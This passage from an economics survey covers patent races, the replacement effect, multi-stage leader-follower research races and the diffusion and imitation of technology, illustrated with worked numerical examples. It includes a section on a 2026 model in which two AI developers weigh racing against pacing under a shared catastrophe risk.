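where 4 is the efficiency effect (13 − 9) and 3 is the amount by which the challenger's gain exceeds the gain of an unthreatened incumbent (9 − 6). At an interest rate of 10%, the two sides are equal when each firm has a 7.5% chance of discovery per year, which means an average wait of 6.7 years. The efficiency effect wins if the discovery is likely to come sooner, and the replacement effect if it is likely to come later.

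For a drastic innovation, the ratio of the incumbent's incentive to the challenger's becomes (16x + 6r) : (16x + 16r), so the challenger always has the stronger incentive. The table shows the incumbent's chance of making the discovery first, for an interest rate of 10% and research costs that rise with the square of effort. When research costs less, the discovery comes sooner.

| Average wait for the discovery | Incumbent's chance in the original example | Incumbent's chance if the innovation is drastic |
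|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 46% | 36% |
| 6.7 years | 50% | 42% |
| 2 years | 53% | 47% |

Neither effect is overwhelming here, but different profit values can produce larger differences in investment. Gilbert notes that, under plausible values, an incumbent invests more than twice as much as the challenger if the old technology is a close substitute for the new one.

When innovations are drastic, an incumbent's position worsens as the number of challengers grows. Vickers's argument implies that an incumbent facing four identical challengers has less than a one-in-five chance of making the next discovery. Reinganum later extended her model to a series of drastic innovations and found that the firm that made the last discovery invests less in the next one than any of its challengers does. Success in one round therefore lowers a firm's chance of leading after the next round.

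Gilbert and Newbery replied that uncertainty was not the main reason for the different results. They had in effect let the incumbent commit to a research budget before the challenger chose one, while in Reinganum's model both choose at the same time. They constructed an example without uncertainty in which the firms choose simultaneously and the challenger is more likely to win. Vickers concluded that both uncertainty and the order of moves matter. He also noticed that the incumbent does best by moving second in models where each firm sets its budget once and loses the money whatever happens. A challenger that has to move first knows that the incumbent will outspend it, so it spends nothing, and the incumbent wins by spending almost nothing. This is a strange result for a race, and models with several steps, in which firms can respond to each other's progress, avoid it.

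### Buying the winner's patent

Another objection to preemption is that the firm that loses the patent can offer to buy it from the winner. In *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (1982), Stephen Salant argued that Gilbert and Newbery's result depends on an unstated assumption that nobody can sell a patent.

Suppose the challenger wins the patent race. The two firms will earn a total of 12 a year if they compete, but 16 if one of them owns both technologies, so a deal would give them an extra 4 to share. Say they agree that the incumbent will buy the patent for 11 a year. Winning is then worth 11 a year to each firm, because the challenger can sell the patent and the incumbent, which keeps its monopoly either way, avoids having to buy it. The incumbent no longer has a stronger motive to win, so the firm that can do the research more cheaply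 will win. Without the possibility of a sale, the incumbent could have beaten a challenger whose research cost up to 4 a year less than its own.

In Salant's argument, the monopoly persists, but either firm could hold it, because the incumbent may buy the new patent or the challenger may buy the old one. Salant saw no reason to expect one outcome more than the other.

In their reply, Gilbert and Newbery pointed out that firms able to trade patents can also trade research inputs. An incumbent could hire the challenger's better researchers before the race and then win the patent. It would prefer this to buying the patent later, unless hiring the researchers was harder to arrange. Selling a patent also has costs, and if these exceed the challenger's advantage in research, the original result holds even if the incumbent does not hire those researchers.

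Vickers thought the original argument holds in most cases. Competition authorities would probably block a sale that creates a monopoly, and an incumbent is often at least as good at research as its challengers because it has more experience. But he accepted that some incumbents are worse at research (an oil company may well be worse than others at developing nuclear power), and that a firm can't always buy the source of a rival's advantage.

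Patent law can make the replacement effect reduce challengers' incentive to innovate. Parra (2019), in *Sequential innovation, patent policy, and the dynamics of the replacement effect*, studied a system in which a new invention may infringe the leader's existing patent. If a court finds infringement, the challenger must compensate the leader for its lost profit. In the drastic version of the example, a challenger that earns 16 but pays 10 in compensation gains 6, no more than an unthreatened incumbent would. Parra found that if courts are likely enough to rule for the leader, followers invest less than the leader throughout the life of its patent. The replacement effect also weakens as the patent nears expiry, because the leader has less profit left to lose.

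### Hard disk drives

In theory, either firm could invest more, so which one does in a given industry has to be measured. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, tried to measure this for makers of hard disk drives between 1981 and 1998. The industry repeatedly moved to smaller disks, and established firms tended to move late. According to an earlier draft (Igami, 2013), only about half of the incumbents ever produced the next generation, and those that did were about two years behind the entrants.

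Igami focused on the shift from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives, because the two sizes competed directly for use in desktop computers. He first estimated how readily buyers switched between the two as prices changed. From this he calculated production costs and the profits firms would earn with any number of competitors. Finally, he estimated the innovation costs that best explained when firms adopted the new drive, entered the market or left it, assuming that they looked ahead and considered their rivals' likely decisions.

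With these estimates, he could simulate the industry without one of the motives. To remove the replacement effect, he split every incumbent into two independent firms, one that made old drives and one that could develop new drives without regard to the old business. To remove preemption, he had firms treat the future number of competitors as something they couldn't influence.

In the published version, displaced profits explain at least 57% of the gap in innovation between incumbents and entrants. The draft breaks the gap down in more detail, though its figures differ somewhat from the final ones. The draft measures the gap as the share of entrants that had adopted the new drive minus the share of incumbents that had, averaged over the first half of the period.

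| Simulation in the 2013 draft | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All motives present | 10.3 |
| Without displaced profits | 5.3 |
| Without preemption | 16.5 |
| Equal innovation costs for incumbents and entrants | 51.7 |

Removing displaced profits cuts the gap by 49%. The draft gives their contribution as 51%, but that is the share of the gap that remained. Preemption had the opposite effect, as the theory predicts, and incumbents would have been even slower without it. Its influence shows in incumbents' estimated chance of adopting the new drive in a given year, which rose to 37% by 1988, just before demand took off. That chance then fell to 1% because about a dozen firms already made the drive and another producer had little to gain.

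The last row suggests that incumbents were slow to innovate despite lower costs, not because they had become less capable. The estimated cost is 4.60 for entrants and 1.99 for incumbents, but the entrants' figure includes the cost of setting up in the industry, and an entrant could recover 4.00 by leaving. Entrants may therefore have been better at the innovation itself. The draft also gives no margins of error for these costs.

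Disk drives were a fairly favourable setting for the replacement effect because so many firms could make the new drive. An incumbent that adopted it early could discourage some rivals but couldn't keep its market to itself, whereas the incumbent in Gilbert and Newbery's model can.

### The present profits of AI developers

For an AI developer, the strength of the replacement effect depends on how large its current profits are relative to the expected value of its next model. None of these studies estimates either quantity. The relevant profit is what the company's existing models earn after the cost of running them, because a new model would displace those earnings. Spending on the next model doesn't reduce this profit, so a company can report a large overall loss and still have profits to displace.

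If those profits are small compared with what the next model could earn, the replacement effect gives a leading developer little reason to hold back. Suppose the incumbent in the example earns only 1 today, and 0.3 if the challenger wins, with the other figures unchanged. The incumbent would gain 15 from the new technology if nobody threatens it and 15.7 if the challenger would otherwise succeed, while the challenger would gain 9. Even for a drastic innovation, an unthreatened incumbent would gain 15, compared with 16 for the challenger. The replacement effect would be stronger for a company whose next model could reduce profits from an older, more profitable business, such as search advertising.

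Present profits also matter less if they won't last. Where rivals release better models every few months, a developer barely prolongs its income by delaying its own, which corresponds to a high x in the formula. But its motive to invest is still weaker than that of Gilbert and Newbery's monopolist, because with several strong developers in the market, winning the next round would not secure a monopoly for any of them, and each would bear only part of the loss if a newcomer succeeded.

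## Multi-stage research races between leaders and followers

When a single discovery decides who leads, a firm cannot be partly ahead. In Reinganum's model, for example, a firm's chance of discovery depends only on its current spending, so past research does not bring it closer to a discovery. In most real research, earlier work does help, and a firm that sees it is falling behind can stop.

### How a month's head start can end a race

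In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed that any head start, however small, can make a rival give up. In their model, two firms with the same technology compete for one patent. Each pays for research at a fixed rate, and its chance of discovery rises with the time it has spent. Neither can speed up, and a firm that stops cannot re-enter. Each knows how much research the other has done, and neither can commit to continuing whatever happens. A firm on its own would expect a profit, but if both firms continued until one made the discovery, each would expect a loss.

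Suppose the patent is worth 100, research costs 20 a year, and the interest rate is zero. A firm's rate of discovery starts at zero and reaches 10% a year after one year of research, 20% after two, and so on. A single firm takes about four years on average to make the discovery and expects a profit of 21. If two firms start together, the discovery comes after 2.8 years on average, and each firm has an even chance of winning the patent and expects to lose 6.

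If one firm starts a month earlier, the follower gives up at once, even though it would still win 49% of the time if both raced to the end. Continuing becomes more attractive the longer the firms have worked, because the discovery is closer and less remains to be spent. About 2.7 months after the follower's start, the leader would expect to break even from then on even if the follower never left. The follower reaches the same point only after 4.2 months. Between those times, the leader is certain to stay, so the follower would expect a loss and leaves. Because both firms can foresee this, the leader has no reason to quit earlier, and the follower has no reason to pay for research it will soon abandon.

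The result depends heavily on the assumption that both firms would lose money if they raced to the end. If research cost 17 a year instead of 20, both could expect a small profit, and a month's head start would not drive either out. The result also depends on the follower having no way to get ahead in accumulated research. The follower could still make the discovery first by luck, but Fudenberg and colleagues show that this chance is not enough to keep it in the race.

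### Separate stages and hidden progress

Leapfrogging becomes possible if a firm must complete one stage of research before it can begin a second. Suppose that a firm always expects to need two more years to finish its current stage, however long it has already worked on it. The first stage costs 22 a year, the second costs 20 a year, and the patent is again worth 100. A firm with no rival expects to make 16. If two firms both continued until one won the patent, each would expect to lose 3.

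Both firms nevertheless start. Once one of them completes the first stage, the other drops out because it would lose money by continuing. The race still ends in a monopoly, but which firm gets it depends on luck in the first stage. The winner of that stage has an expected profit of 60 from then on. Each firm has an even chance of winning it, and the stage lasts a year on average when two firms attempt it, so each firm's expected profit at the start is 30 − 22 = 8.

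In this example experience does not help, so nobody can be ahead within a stage. If experience raised the chance of completing the first stage, the costs and probabilities would determine whether a small head start is decisive. The follower might leave immediately, race until a certain date, or carry on unless the leader completes the first stage early.

A follower can also catch up by speeding up before the leader notices. In another version of the model, the research itself involves no luck. Each firm needs a fixed number of steps to reach the patent, and in each period it can take no steps, one step, or two steps at more than twice the cost of one. It learns what its rival did only after the period ends. Suppose the patent is worth 20, one step costs 1 and two steps cost 3. If two firms are level with six steps to go, both take two steps per period. Each spends 9 for an even chance of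 winning 20 and expects a profit of 1, whereas a single firm would take one step per period, spend 6 and keep 14.

A follower that is two or more steps behind gives up, because even a sprint cannot bring it level before the leader can respond. When the follower is one step behind, both firms choose at random. If the leader were certain to walk, the follower would sprint and draw level, but if the follower were certain to quit, the leader would walk to save money. With three steps left for the leader and four for the follower, the leader walks with probability 3/7 and the follower sprints with probability 1/9, so the follower draws level in that period only about 5% of the time.

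Shorter periods let each firm see sooner what the other is doing. In the limit, the follower quits whenever it is behind at all, as in the version with a month's head start. Good information about rivals therefore protects the leader in this model. A more valuable patent makes the leader less secure, because level firms sprint for longer and leapfrogging becomes more likely.

### Races without a finish line

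Because firms in most industries don't compete for one final prize, many later models have them climb a ladder instead. Each step improves quality or lowers cost by the same percentage, and the firms' profits at any time depend on the number of steps between them. If a step is worth 10%, a three-step lead is a ratio of 1.33 and a four-step lead is a ratio of 1.46, so the ratio lead compounds as the gap in steps grows. If both firms make the same effort, the gap stays the same on average, as at p = 1 in the growth law. Whether it grows or shrinks depends on which firm tries harder.

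Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, found that the gap between two firms tends to move in the direction that gives them greater joint payoffs. Suppose one more step would raise the value of the leader's position from 60 to 70 and lower the follower's from 20 to 14. The leader would gain 10 by widening the gap, while the follower would avoid a loss of 6 by preventing it. The leader has the stronger incentive because the step would raise the combined value of their positions from 80 to 84.

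Joint payoffs are joint profits minus joint research costs. The effect on profits resembles the efficiency effect, since a dominant firm and a weak one usually earn more together than two equal rivals. Costs matter partly because firms can reduce their effort at the ends of the range, for instance when a follower is too far behind to keep trying. Both firms then save on research, so the race tends to move towards such states.

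Budd and colleagues also found a self-reinforcing cost effect, in which firms' expectations about how the gap will change influence how hard they work, which in turn influences the gap. In some of their simulations, this made the follower work harder than the leader even though every other effect favoured the leader. So the same profits and costs need not lead to increasing dominance.

### Choosing a different research path

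In the models so far, firms choose how much effort to make. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) instead fixes each firm's research budget and lets the firm choose between two research paths. The two firms succeed or fail together if they take the same path, and their results are independent if they take different ones. Their profits always add up to the same total, which rules out the joint-profit effect.

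Suppose the leader is one step ahead with one round left. The winner gets the whole prize, and the two split it if they end level. The better path succeeds 50% of the time and the worse one 40%. If both take the better path, they succeed or fail together, so the follower cannot draw level. If the follower takes the worse path instead, it draws level when its path succeeds and the leader's fails, which has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The follower therefore gains by choosing a different path, so the leader prefers to copy the follower's choice.

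Since neither knows the other's choice, both choose at random. The leader takes the better path 60% of the time and the follower 40% of the time. On average the leader advances by 0.46 steps and the follower by 0.44, so the expected gap grows slightly. The follower accepts slower expected progress in exchange for a chance of succeeding when the leader fails.

Cabral proves this for races that continue indefinitely. In the basic version, the leader must already be far ahead and the two paths must be almost equally good. If one path is much better, both firms take it, because in a continuing race a follower also has something to lose by falling further behind. Cabral compares the leader to the leading boat in a two-boat sailing race, which copies its rival's course. He notes that the best strategy is much more complicated with more than two boats, and suspects that the same is true of research.

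### Level rivals and distant followers

Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2000), in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, modeled an economy in which each industry is a race between two firms. A follower must catch up with the leader before it can take the lead. Firms that are level earn little because they compete on price, and a firm escapes that competition by moving ahead. Its incentive to innovate therefore depends on how much more a leader earns than a level firm, and tougher competition can increase this difference even while it reduces overall profits.

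The simplest case limits the lead to one step, so a leader stops doing research. Suppose the leader earns 10 a year and the follower nothing, the interest rate is 5%, and succeeding at a rate of x per year costs 50x². Lower profits for level firms represent tougher competition.

| Yearly profit of each level firm | Success rate of each level firm | Success rate of a follower | Average length of a lead | Share of time firms are level |
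|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30% a year | 19% a year | 5.2 years | 24% |
| 2 | 35% a year | 17% a year | 5.9 years | 19% |
| 0 | 40% a year | 15% a year | 6.6 years | 16% |

Tougher competition makes level firms try harder to get ahead but gives a follower less reason to catch up, so leads last longer. In this example it also makes advances at the technological frontier about 12% rarer, because firms spend less time level. In most of the cases Aghion and colleagues examined, however, tougher competition speeds up growth.

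Easier imitation shortens leads. Adding imitation to the middle row, at a rate that would by itself close the gap in ten years on average, cuts the average lead from 5.9 to 4.5 years. But frontier advances become about 15% more frequent, because the firms are level more often and level firms innovate most. Very easy imitation makes advances less frequent, because a lead then ends too soon to be worth winning.

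When leads can exceed one step, how hard a distant follower tries depends on how it catches up. Aghion and colleagues assume that one success closes the whole gap. If steps are small and buyers see some difference between the products, a follower three steps behind tries about three times as hard as one a single step behind, because it has about three times as much to gain. Each success also closes three steps instead of one. On average, catching up therefore reduces the gap nine times as fast as the leader's research extends it, so large leads decay quickly. If the products are identical, however, level firms earn nothing, so a follower hardly tries.

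Acemoglu and Akcigit (2012), in *Intellectual Property Rights Policy, Competition and Innovation*, note that when followers have to close the gap one step at a time, a large gap generally discourages research by both firms. They cite evidence from British industries, published by Aghion and co-authors in 2005, as consistent with firms doing more research when the gap is small. This fits the idea that firms do research to escape competition, but it doesn't show how fast a large lead decays. If both firms slow down, the lead may last because neither is working to change it.

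### Protection that grows with the lead

In Acemoglu and Akcigit's model, the government sets how soon a patent expires and can vary this with the size of the leader's lead. They find that growth and welfare benefit most from weak protection for small leads and strong protection for large ones. This contradicts a conjecture they attribute to Aghion and colleagues, that if research is greatest when firms are close, policy should protect small leads and let followers copy distant leaders.

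A firm's incentive to do research depends on how much better its next position would be. Suppose that a one-step leader earns 6 a year, a two-step leader earns 8, and both lose everything when their patent expires. At an interest rate of 5%, and ignoring further research by either firm, the two positions are worth 120 and 160 if patents never expire, so the second step adds 40. If every patent has a 10% chance of expiring each year, the positions are worth 40 and about 53, so the second step adds only 13. If only the one-step leader's patent can expire, the positions are worth 40 and 160, so the second step adds 120.

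Stronger protection for firms with large leads also motivates firms with smaller leads, since each step brings them closer to that protection. Acemoglu and Akcigit call this effect a trickle-down of incentives. In their calibrated model, the best policy of this kind raises growth from 1.86% to 2.04% a year, which would make output about 9% higher after fifty years. Weakening protection equally for all leaders reduces growth.

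The policy is meant to maximise welfare, not to limit dominance, and it works by making a large lead harder to lose. A rule that lets followers copy small leads but not large ones pushes small leads towards zero and helps large ones survive. A head start would then matter little unless it was large enough to be protected from copying.

### How long market leaders stay ahead

The theory allows leads to grow or shrink, so how long they last in practice is an empirical question. Kato and Honjo (2009), in *The persistence of market leadership*, found that market leaders in Japanese manufacturing kept their position for an average of 20 years from 1975. Leadership tended to last longer in capital-intensive industries and in those with legal cartels.

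Whether 20 years is long depends on what one would expect from luck alone. *Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate* (Sutton, 2004) compares real industries with a benchmark in which the gap between two firms tends neither to widen nor to narrow. Even in that benchmark, leads last surprisingly long. If two firms are level at the start of a twenty-year period, there is a 50% chance that neither overtakes the other in the last ten years.

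Sutton used yearly market shares in 45 narrowly defined Japanese industries, such as beer, margarine and cash registers, from 1974 to 1999. He chose Japan partly because mergers, which would confuse the record, were rare there. He found that the typical yearly change in a firm's share rises with the square root of the share, so a firm with 40% of the market has swings twice as large in percentage points as a firm with 10%, but half as large relative to its size. He used this relationship to simulate how often the second-largest firm should overtake the leader by chance.

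Starting from the fifth year of the data, the benchmark predicts that this happens in 8.2 industries within five years and 14.7 within fifteen. The actual numbers were 9 and 11. Eleven is within the 95% range of 9.4 to 18.9, but when Sutton repeated the comparison from four different starting years, two of the results fell outside the 95% range. In a second test, he took the 18 industries in which the top two firms had drawn level early enough and split the time after that in half. The benchmark predicts another change of leader during the second half in 9 of these industries, but it happened in only 5. The difference just reaches statistical significance in a one-sided test.

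In the published version, Sutton (2007) concluded that leadership lasts longer than the benchmark predicts in at least some industries. The difference is modest, and chance alone would produce much of what looks like the effect of an early lead. The data also cannot show whether the extra persistence comes from feedback or from leaders that were simply better run. Sutton found very different patterns in industries that otherwise looked alike, which is perhaps what the models would lead us to expect, since their results depend so much on costs and on what firms believe about each other.

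### Racing when both firms share the danger

In all of these races, the only harm a competitor can suffer is being left behind. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, 2026) adds a danger that both firms share. Fudenberg and Koh responded to a proposal by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, to slow the development of AI so that safety research can catch up. They studied when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

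In the model, each firm chooses how fast to develop its capabilities, up to a maximum speed, while safety improves at a fixed speed below that maximum. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls, by a smaller amount, with its rival's. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does.

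Suppose that a year of full-speed development multiplies a firm's own profit by 1.82 (α = 0.6, where e^0.6 = 1.82) and cuts its rival's by a third (β = 0.4). Safety advances at half of full speed (g = 0.5), the interest rate is 30%, and disaster strikes at a constant rate λ whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. If both firms race, their profits grow faster than if both pace themselves, by

(1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 percentage points a year

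If λ is below 10% a year, the extra profit is worth the risk and the firms race. If one firm slows down while its rival keeps racing, its annual profit growth is lower by (1 − g)α, or 30 percentage points. With λ between 10% and 30%, the firms may therefore either race or pace. Each firm races if it expects the other to race, though both would be better off pacing. Above 30%, a leader would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

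This assumes that each firm sees at once when the other speeds up. But AI companies have internal models that they haven't released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag before an internal model becomes public and begins to affect profits and risk. If both firms start at the slower pace, one can secretly race for the length of the lag before the other notices and starts racing too.

With a lag of one year, the cheating firm gains half a year's worth of full-speed progress on its rival. It keeps this lead because both firms then develop at the same maximum speed, and it earns 1.65 times as much as its rival until disaster strikes. At λ = 20%, pacing is worth 5 times a firm's current yearly profit. Cheating is worth 3.3 times that profit if the rival responds at once, 4.0 times with a lag of one year, and 5.1 times with a lag of three. The threat of a race therefore stops being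 enough to prevent cheating at some lag between one and three years.

| Disaster rate λ | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| below 10% a year | none |
| 12% a year | 0.5 years |
| 15% a year | 1.3 years |
| 20% a year | 2.9 years |
| 25% a year | 5.5 years |
| 30% a year or more | any |

The figures in years depend on the assumed profits, but the pattern is general. A longer lag makes the slower pace harder to sustain when the danger is moderate. If the danger is great enough, a firm keeps to the slower pace whatever its rival does, so it doesn't need to observe the rival.

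Hidden progress gives two level firms a reason to break away from each other in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas in the 1983 model it kept a follower in the race by giving it a chance to catch up unseen. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag before they see each other's progress by letting outside evaluators track and report on their internal research. This would make a slower pace possible in more cases but would not ensure it, because both firms racing remains an equilibrium at every lag. The model also leaves out copying, so a firm that gains a lead in secret keeps all of it when its rival finds out.

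## Imitation and the spread of technology to followers

Copying something usually costs less than discovering it, so a follower may be able to narrow a lead without matching the leader's research. In the 1950s the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron described this as the advantage of backwardness. Countries that industrialised late, such as Germany and Russia, could borrow machines and methods that Britain had taken generations to develop, and the further behind they were, the more they could borrow. Their industries could therefore grow in sudden spurts.

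### A model of catching up

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, expressed a similar idea as an equation. Let T be the level of technology that a country would have if it adopted every new technique at once, and A the level it actually uses. Then

dA/dt = Φ·(T − A)

where Φ is the speed at which the country closes the gap. Nelson and Phelps assumed that Φ rises with education. Their evidence came from American agriculture, where better-educated farmers took up productive innovations earlier, presumably because they could judge from farm journals and official advice which ones would pay. Less educated farmers sensibly waited until they had seen a friend succeed. (Nelson and Phelps admitted that part of this correlation may be spurious, since prosperous and progressive farming families could also afford more schooling.)

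Suppose T grows at a constant rate λ. A country far behind has a lot to copy and grows faster than λ. Its growth slows as the gap narrows, until it also grows at λ and T stays ahead of A by a constant percentage, λ/Φ. If λ is 2% a year and Φ is 5%, the frontier stays 40% ahead. More education reduces this gap but doesn't change the country's long-run growth rate, and the gap closes completely only if the frontier stops moving.

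Nelson and Phelps's follower makes no discoveries of its own. To compare two competitors that both do research, give each its own constant growth rate, g_L for the leader and g_F for the follower, and let the follower copy as well:

dx_L/dt = g_L·x_L

dx_F/dt = g_F·x_F + δ·(x_L − x_F)

The diffusion rate δ is the fraction of the gap that the follower closes per unit of time by copying or learning from the leader. At δ = 0.2 per year, a follower that only copies would close half of its gap to a stationary leader in 3.5 years. The ratio lead r changes according to

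(dr/dt)/r = g_L − g_F − δ·(r − 1)

and settles where the right-hand side is zero, at

r = 1 + (g_L − g_F)/δ

If the leader would grow 10 percentage points a year faster without copying, and δ is 0.2, the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's approaches 1.5. A ratio that starts at 3 falls to 1.69 after five years and 1.54 after ten, while one that starts at 1 rises to 1.35 after five years. The final ratio depends only on δ and the difference in growth rates, not on the original head start. Without copying, the ratio would keep rising indefinitely.

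Nelson and Phelps also considered a simpler model, in which a country always uses the best technology of a fixed number of years ago. The two models give different predictions when progress speeds up. If the frontier grows at 10% a year and Φ is 0.2, the catch-up model gives a ratio of frontier technology to the country's own of 1.5, which is a lag of 4.1 years. If frontier growth rises to 40%, the ratio rises to 3 but the lag falls to 2.7 years. In the fixed-lag model, the lag would stay at 4.1 years and the ratio would rise to 5.1. Nelson and Phelps preferred the catch-up model, partly because they thought adoption should speed up when the techniques a country has not yet introduced become more profitable.

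### What a follower needs in order to copy

Many poor countries have long had much to copy and have not caught up. The economic historian Moses Abramovitz argued in 1986 that backwardness helps only countries with enough "social capability", which includes education and institutions that can finance and run large enterprises. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal similarly argued in 1990 that a firm's ability to recognise, assimilate and use outside knowledge, which they called its absorptive capacity, depends largely on what the firm already knows. A firm's own research therefore also helps it to copy, and a firm that stops doing research in a fast-moving field may after a few years be unable to understand what its rivals are doing.

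If so, δ may fall as the lead grows. Suppose δ is inversely proportional to the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, so that a follower at half the leader's level closes the gap at half the usual rate. With δ = 0.2 for small gaps, the ratio settles at 2 instead of 1.5 when growth differs by 10 points a year, and at 4 instead of 1.75 when it differs by 15. At 20 points or more, the follower falls further behind for ever. This can't happen with a constant δ, because the benefit of copying, relative to the follower's size, then grows without limit as the follower falls behind.

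### Copying against feedback

Feedback can widen a lead while copying narrows it. The following derivation, which combines the growth law with the copying term, is original to this text. Let

dx_L/dt = k·x_L^p

dx_F/dt = k·x_F^p + δ·(x_L − x_F)

and let g be the leader's current growth rate, k·x_L^(p−1). Subtracting the follower's percentage growth from the leader's gives

(dr/dt)/r = g·(1 − r^(1−p)) − δ·(r − 1)

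For a small lead, the first term is close to g·(p − 1)·(r − 1). The lead therefore compounds only if

(p − 1)·g > δ

Suppose that p is 1.4 and copying closes half of the gap each year, so δ is 0.69. A small lead then compounds only if the growth rate exceeds 0.69/0.4 = 1.73 per year, which means that output doubles in less than about five months. More generally, output must double in less than (p − 1) times the time copying takes to halve the gap. If p is 1 or less, no growth rate is high enough.

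Faster growth affects whether a lead compounds only when followers copy the leader. It then strengthens the effect of feedback while the copying rate δ stays the same. But if everything that speeds up the leader's research also speeds up copying, so that δ rises in proportion to the growth rate g, faster growth doesn't affect whether the lead grows or shrinks.

For larger leads, the outcome depends heavily on whether δ stays constant. The table gives the doubling time below which a lead compounds, assuming that p = 1.4 and that copying closes half of a small gap each year.

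| Ratio lead | Required doubling time if δ is constant | Required doubling time if δ falls in proportion to the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| just above 1 | 4.8 months | 4.8 months |
| 1.5 | 3.6 months | 5.4 months |
| 2 | 2.9 months | 5.8 months |
| 5 | 1.4 months | 7.1 months |
| 10 | 0.8 months | 8.0 months |

With a constant δ, a leader must grow faster to keep a larger lead compounding. If distant followers find copying harder, a leader that gets far enough ahead can pull away at a growth rate that would have been too slow to widen a small lead.

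A lead can also decay first and compound later, because growth accelerates when p is above 1. Suppose δ stays at 0.69 and the leader's output initially takes a year to double. A small percentage lead then shrinks for 2.2 years, to 56% of its original size, while output grows tenfold. After that, growth is fast enough for the lead to widen, and it returns to its original size about a year later. By then, output is 265 times its starting level and is doubling every 39 days. If growth levels off before that point, the leader ends up with a smaller percentage lead than it started with.

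### How quickly firms copy each other

Industrial secrets don't seem to last long. In data from 100 American firms, published in 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield found that rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and about the detailed nature and operation of the product or process within about a year. Know-how spreads partly through conversation. Von Hippel (1988) points out in *The Sources of Innovation* that engineers often can't find what they need in publications, and that the people most likely to know it often work for competitors.

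Published research spreads somewhat faster than technology. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to measure how long ideas take to pass between firms. It reports a typical lag of 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology among the same companies.

A firm that knows about a new product still needs time and money to imitate it. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield summarises his 1981 study with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner on the cost of legal imitation. The study covered 48 new products from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Rivals had already imitated 34 of these, and the innovators estimated the cost and time of imitation for the other 14. On average, imitation cost 65% as much as the original innovation and took 70% as long, measured from the start of the imitator's research to the launch of its product.

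Individual products differed widely from the averages. For about half of them, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as innovation. For about one in seven, it cost at least as much as innovation, often because making related products had given the innovator know-how that patents did not reveal and rivals could not easily get. Experience can therefore protect a lead even when everyone can see the product.

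Firms estimated that patents had raised the cost of imitation by only 11% for the median patented product. The increase was about 30% for prescription drugs, whose composition rivals could otherwise often determine cheaply, but only about 7% in electronics and machinery. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation easier by forcing the innovator to disclose a secret.

An imitator's starting date matters as much as its speed. Suppose a new product takes four years from the first research to launch, and a rival needs 70% of that time to copy it. If the rival starts when the details leak out a year after the launch, its version appears 3.8 years after the original. If it hears of the project 18 months after the work began and starts at once, its version appears only about four months after the original, though the rival might need longer without a finished product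 to study.

Rivals had imitated 60% of the successful patented products in the sample within four years of launch. If imitation was equally likely at any time, this implies a rate of about 0.23 per year. If δ had this value, a gap would halve in three years, and with p = 1.4 a small lead would compound only if output doubled at least every 14 or 15 months. The rate is rough because it counts only the first imitator, so any particular rival probably copied more slowly. It also leaves out unsuccessful products, which rivals had little reason to copy.

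### How slowly technology spreads between countries

Technologies often take decades to spread from one country to another. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention.

Comin and Hobijn had to infer most of these dates. In their model, the use of a technology grows quickly just after it arrives and then more slowly, so the shape of the curve indicates when it began. In the 2008 draft, they estimated that steam and motor merchant ships were adopted in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. They left out about a third of the country-technology pairs because the method gave implausible or imprecise dates for them. The remaining pairs had an average lag of 47 years in the draft and a median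 of 35, so some very slow cases raise the average.

Newer technologies have spread faster. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, a technology invented ten years later arrived 4.3 years sooner after its invention. The 2003 cutoff in the data probably exaggerates this trend, because a country that had not adopted the internet by then could not appear with a long lag. But the trend was almost the same for technologies invented before 1950, for which the cutoff matters less.

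These lags imply a very low δ. In the draft's model, each extra year of lag lowers a country's income by about 2%, so 35 more years of lag halve it. At 2% annual growth, a lag of 45 years puts the frontier at 2.5 times the follower's level. In Nelson and Phelps's model, a follower that only copies would settle at that ratio if it closed 1.4% of the gap a year, about a sixteenth of the rate implied by Mansfield's products. Countries have to build railways and train mechanics, while a firm in the same industry already has most of what it needs.

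A country's diffusion rate, δ, can also change over time. Hong Kong, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore often adopted technologies invented before 1950 later than sub-Saharan Africa did, but they adopted newer ones about as quickly as rich countries. More generally, Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *Technology Diffusion and Postwar Growth*, found that the countries that caught up most with the United States after the Second World War were those that had sped up their adoption of new technologies.

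Followers can remain behind after a technology reaches them. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that adoption lags in rich and poor countries have converged over the past two centuries, while the extent to which countries use a technology once they have it has diverged. A poor country may now get its first mobile phones or tractors soon after a rich one and still have far fewer per person decades later, so a short adoption lag can understate how far behind the country is.

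### Has copying slowed down in the United States?

Akcigit and Ates (2023), in *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?*, argue that American firms now learn more slowly from the leaders in their industries, and that this explains several apparently separate trends. Since about 1980, sales have become more concentrated in the largest firms, profits and markups have risen, and workers' share of output has fallen. Fewer new firms have entered, workers have moved between firms less, and the productivity gap between the best firms and the rest has widened.

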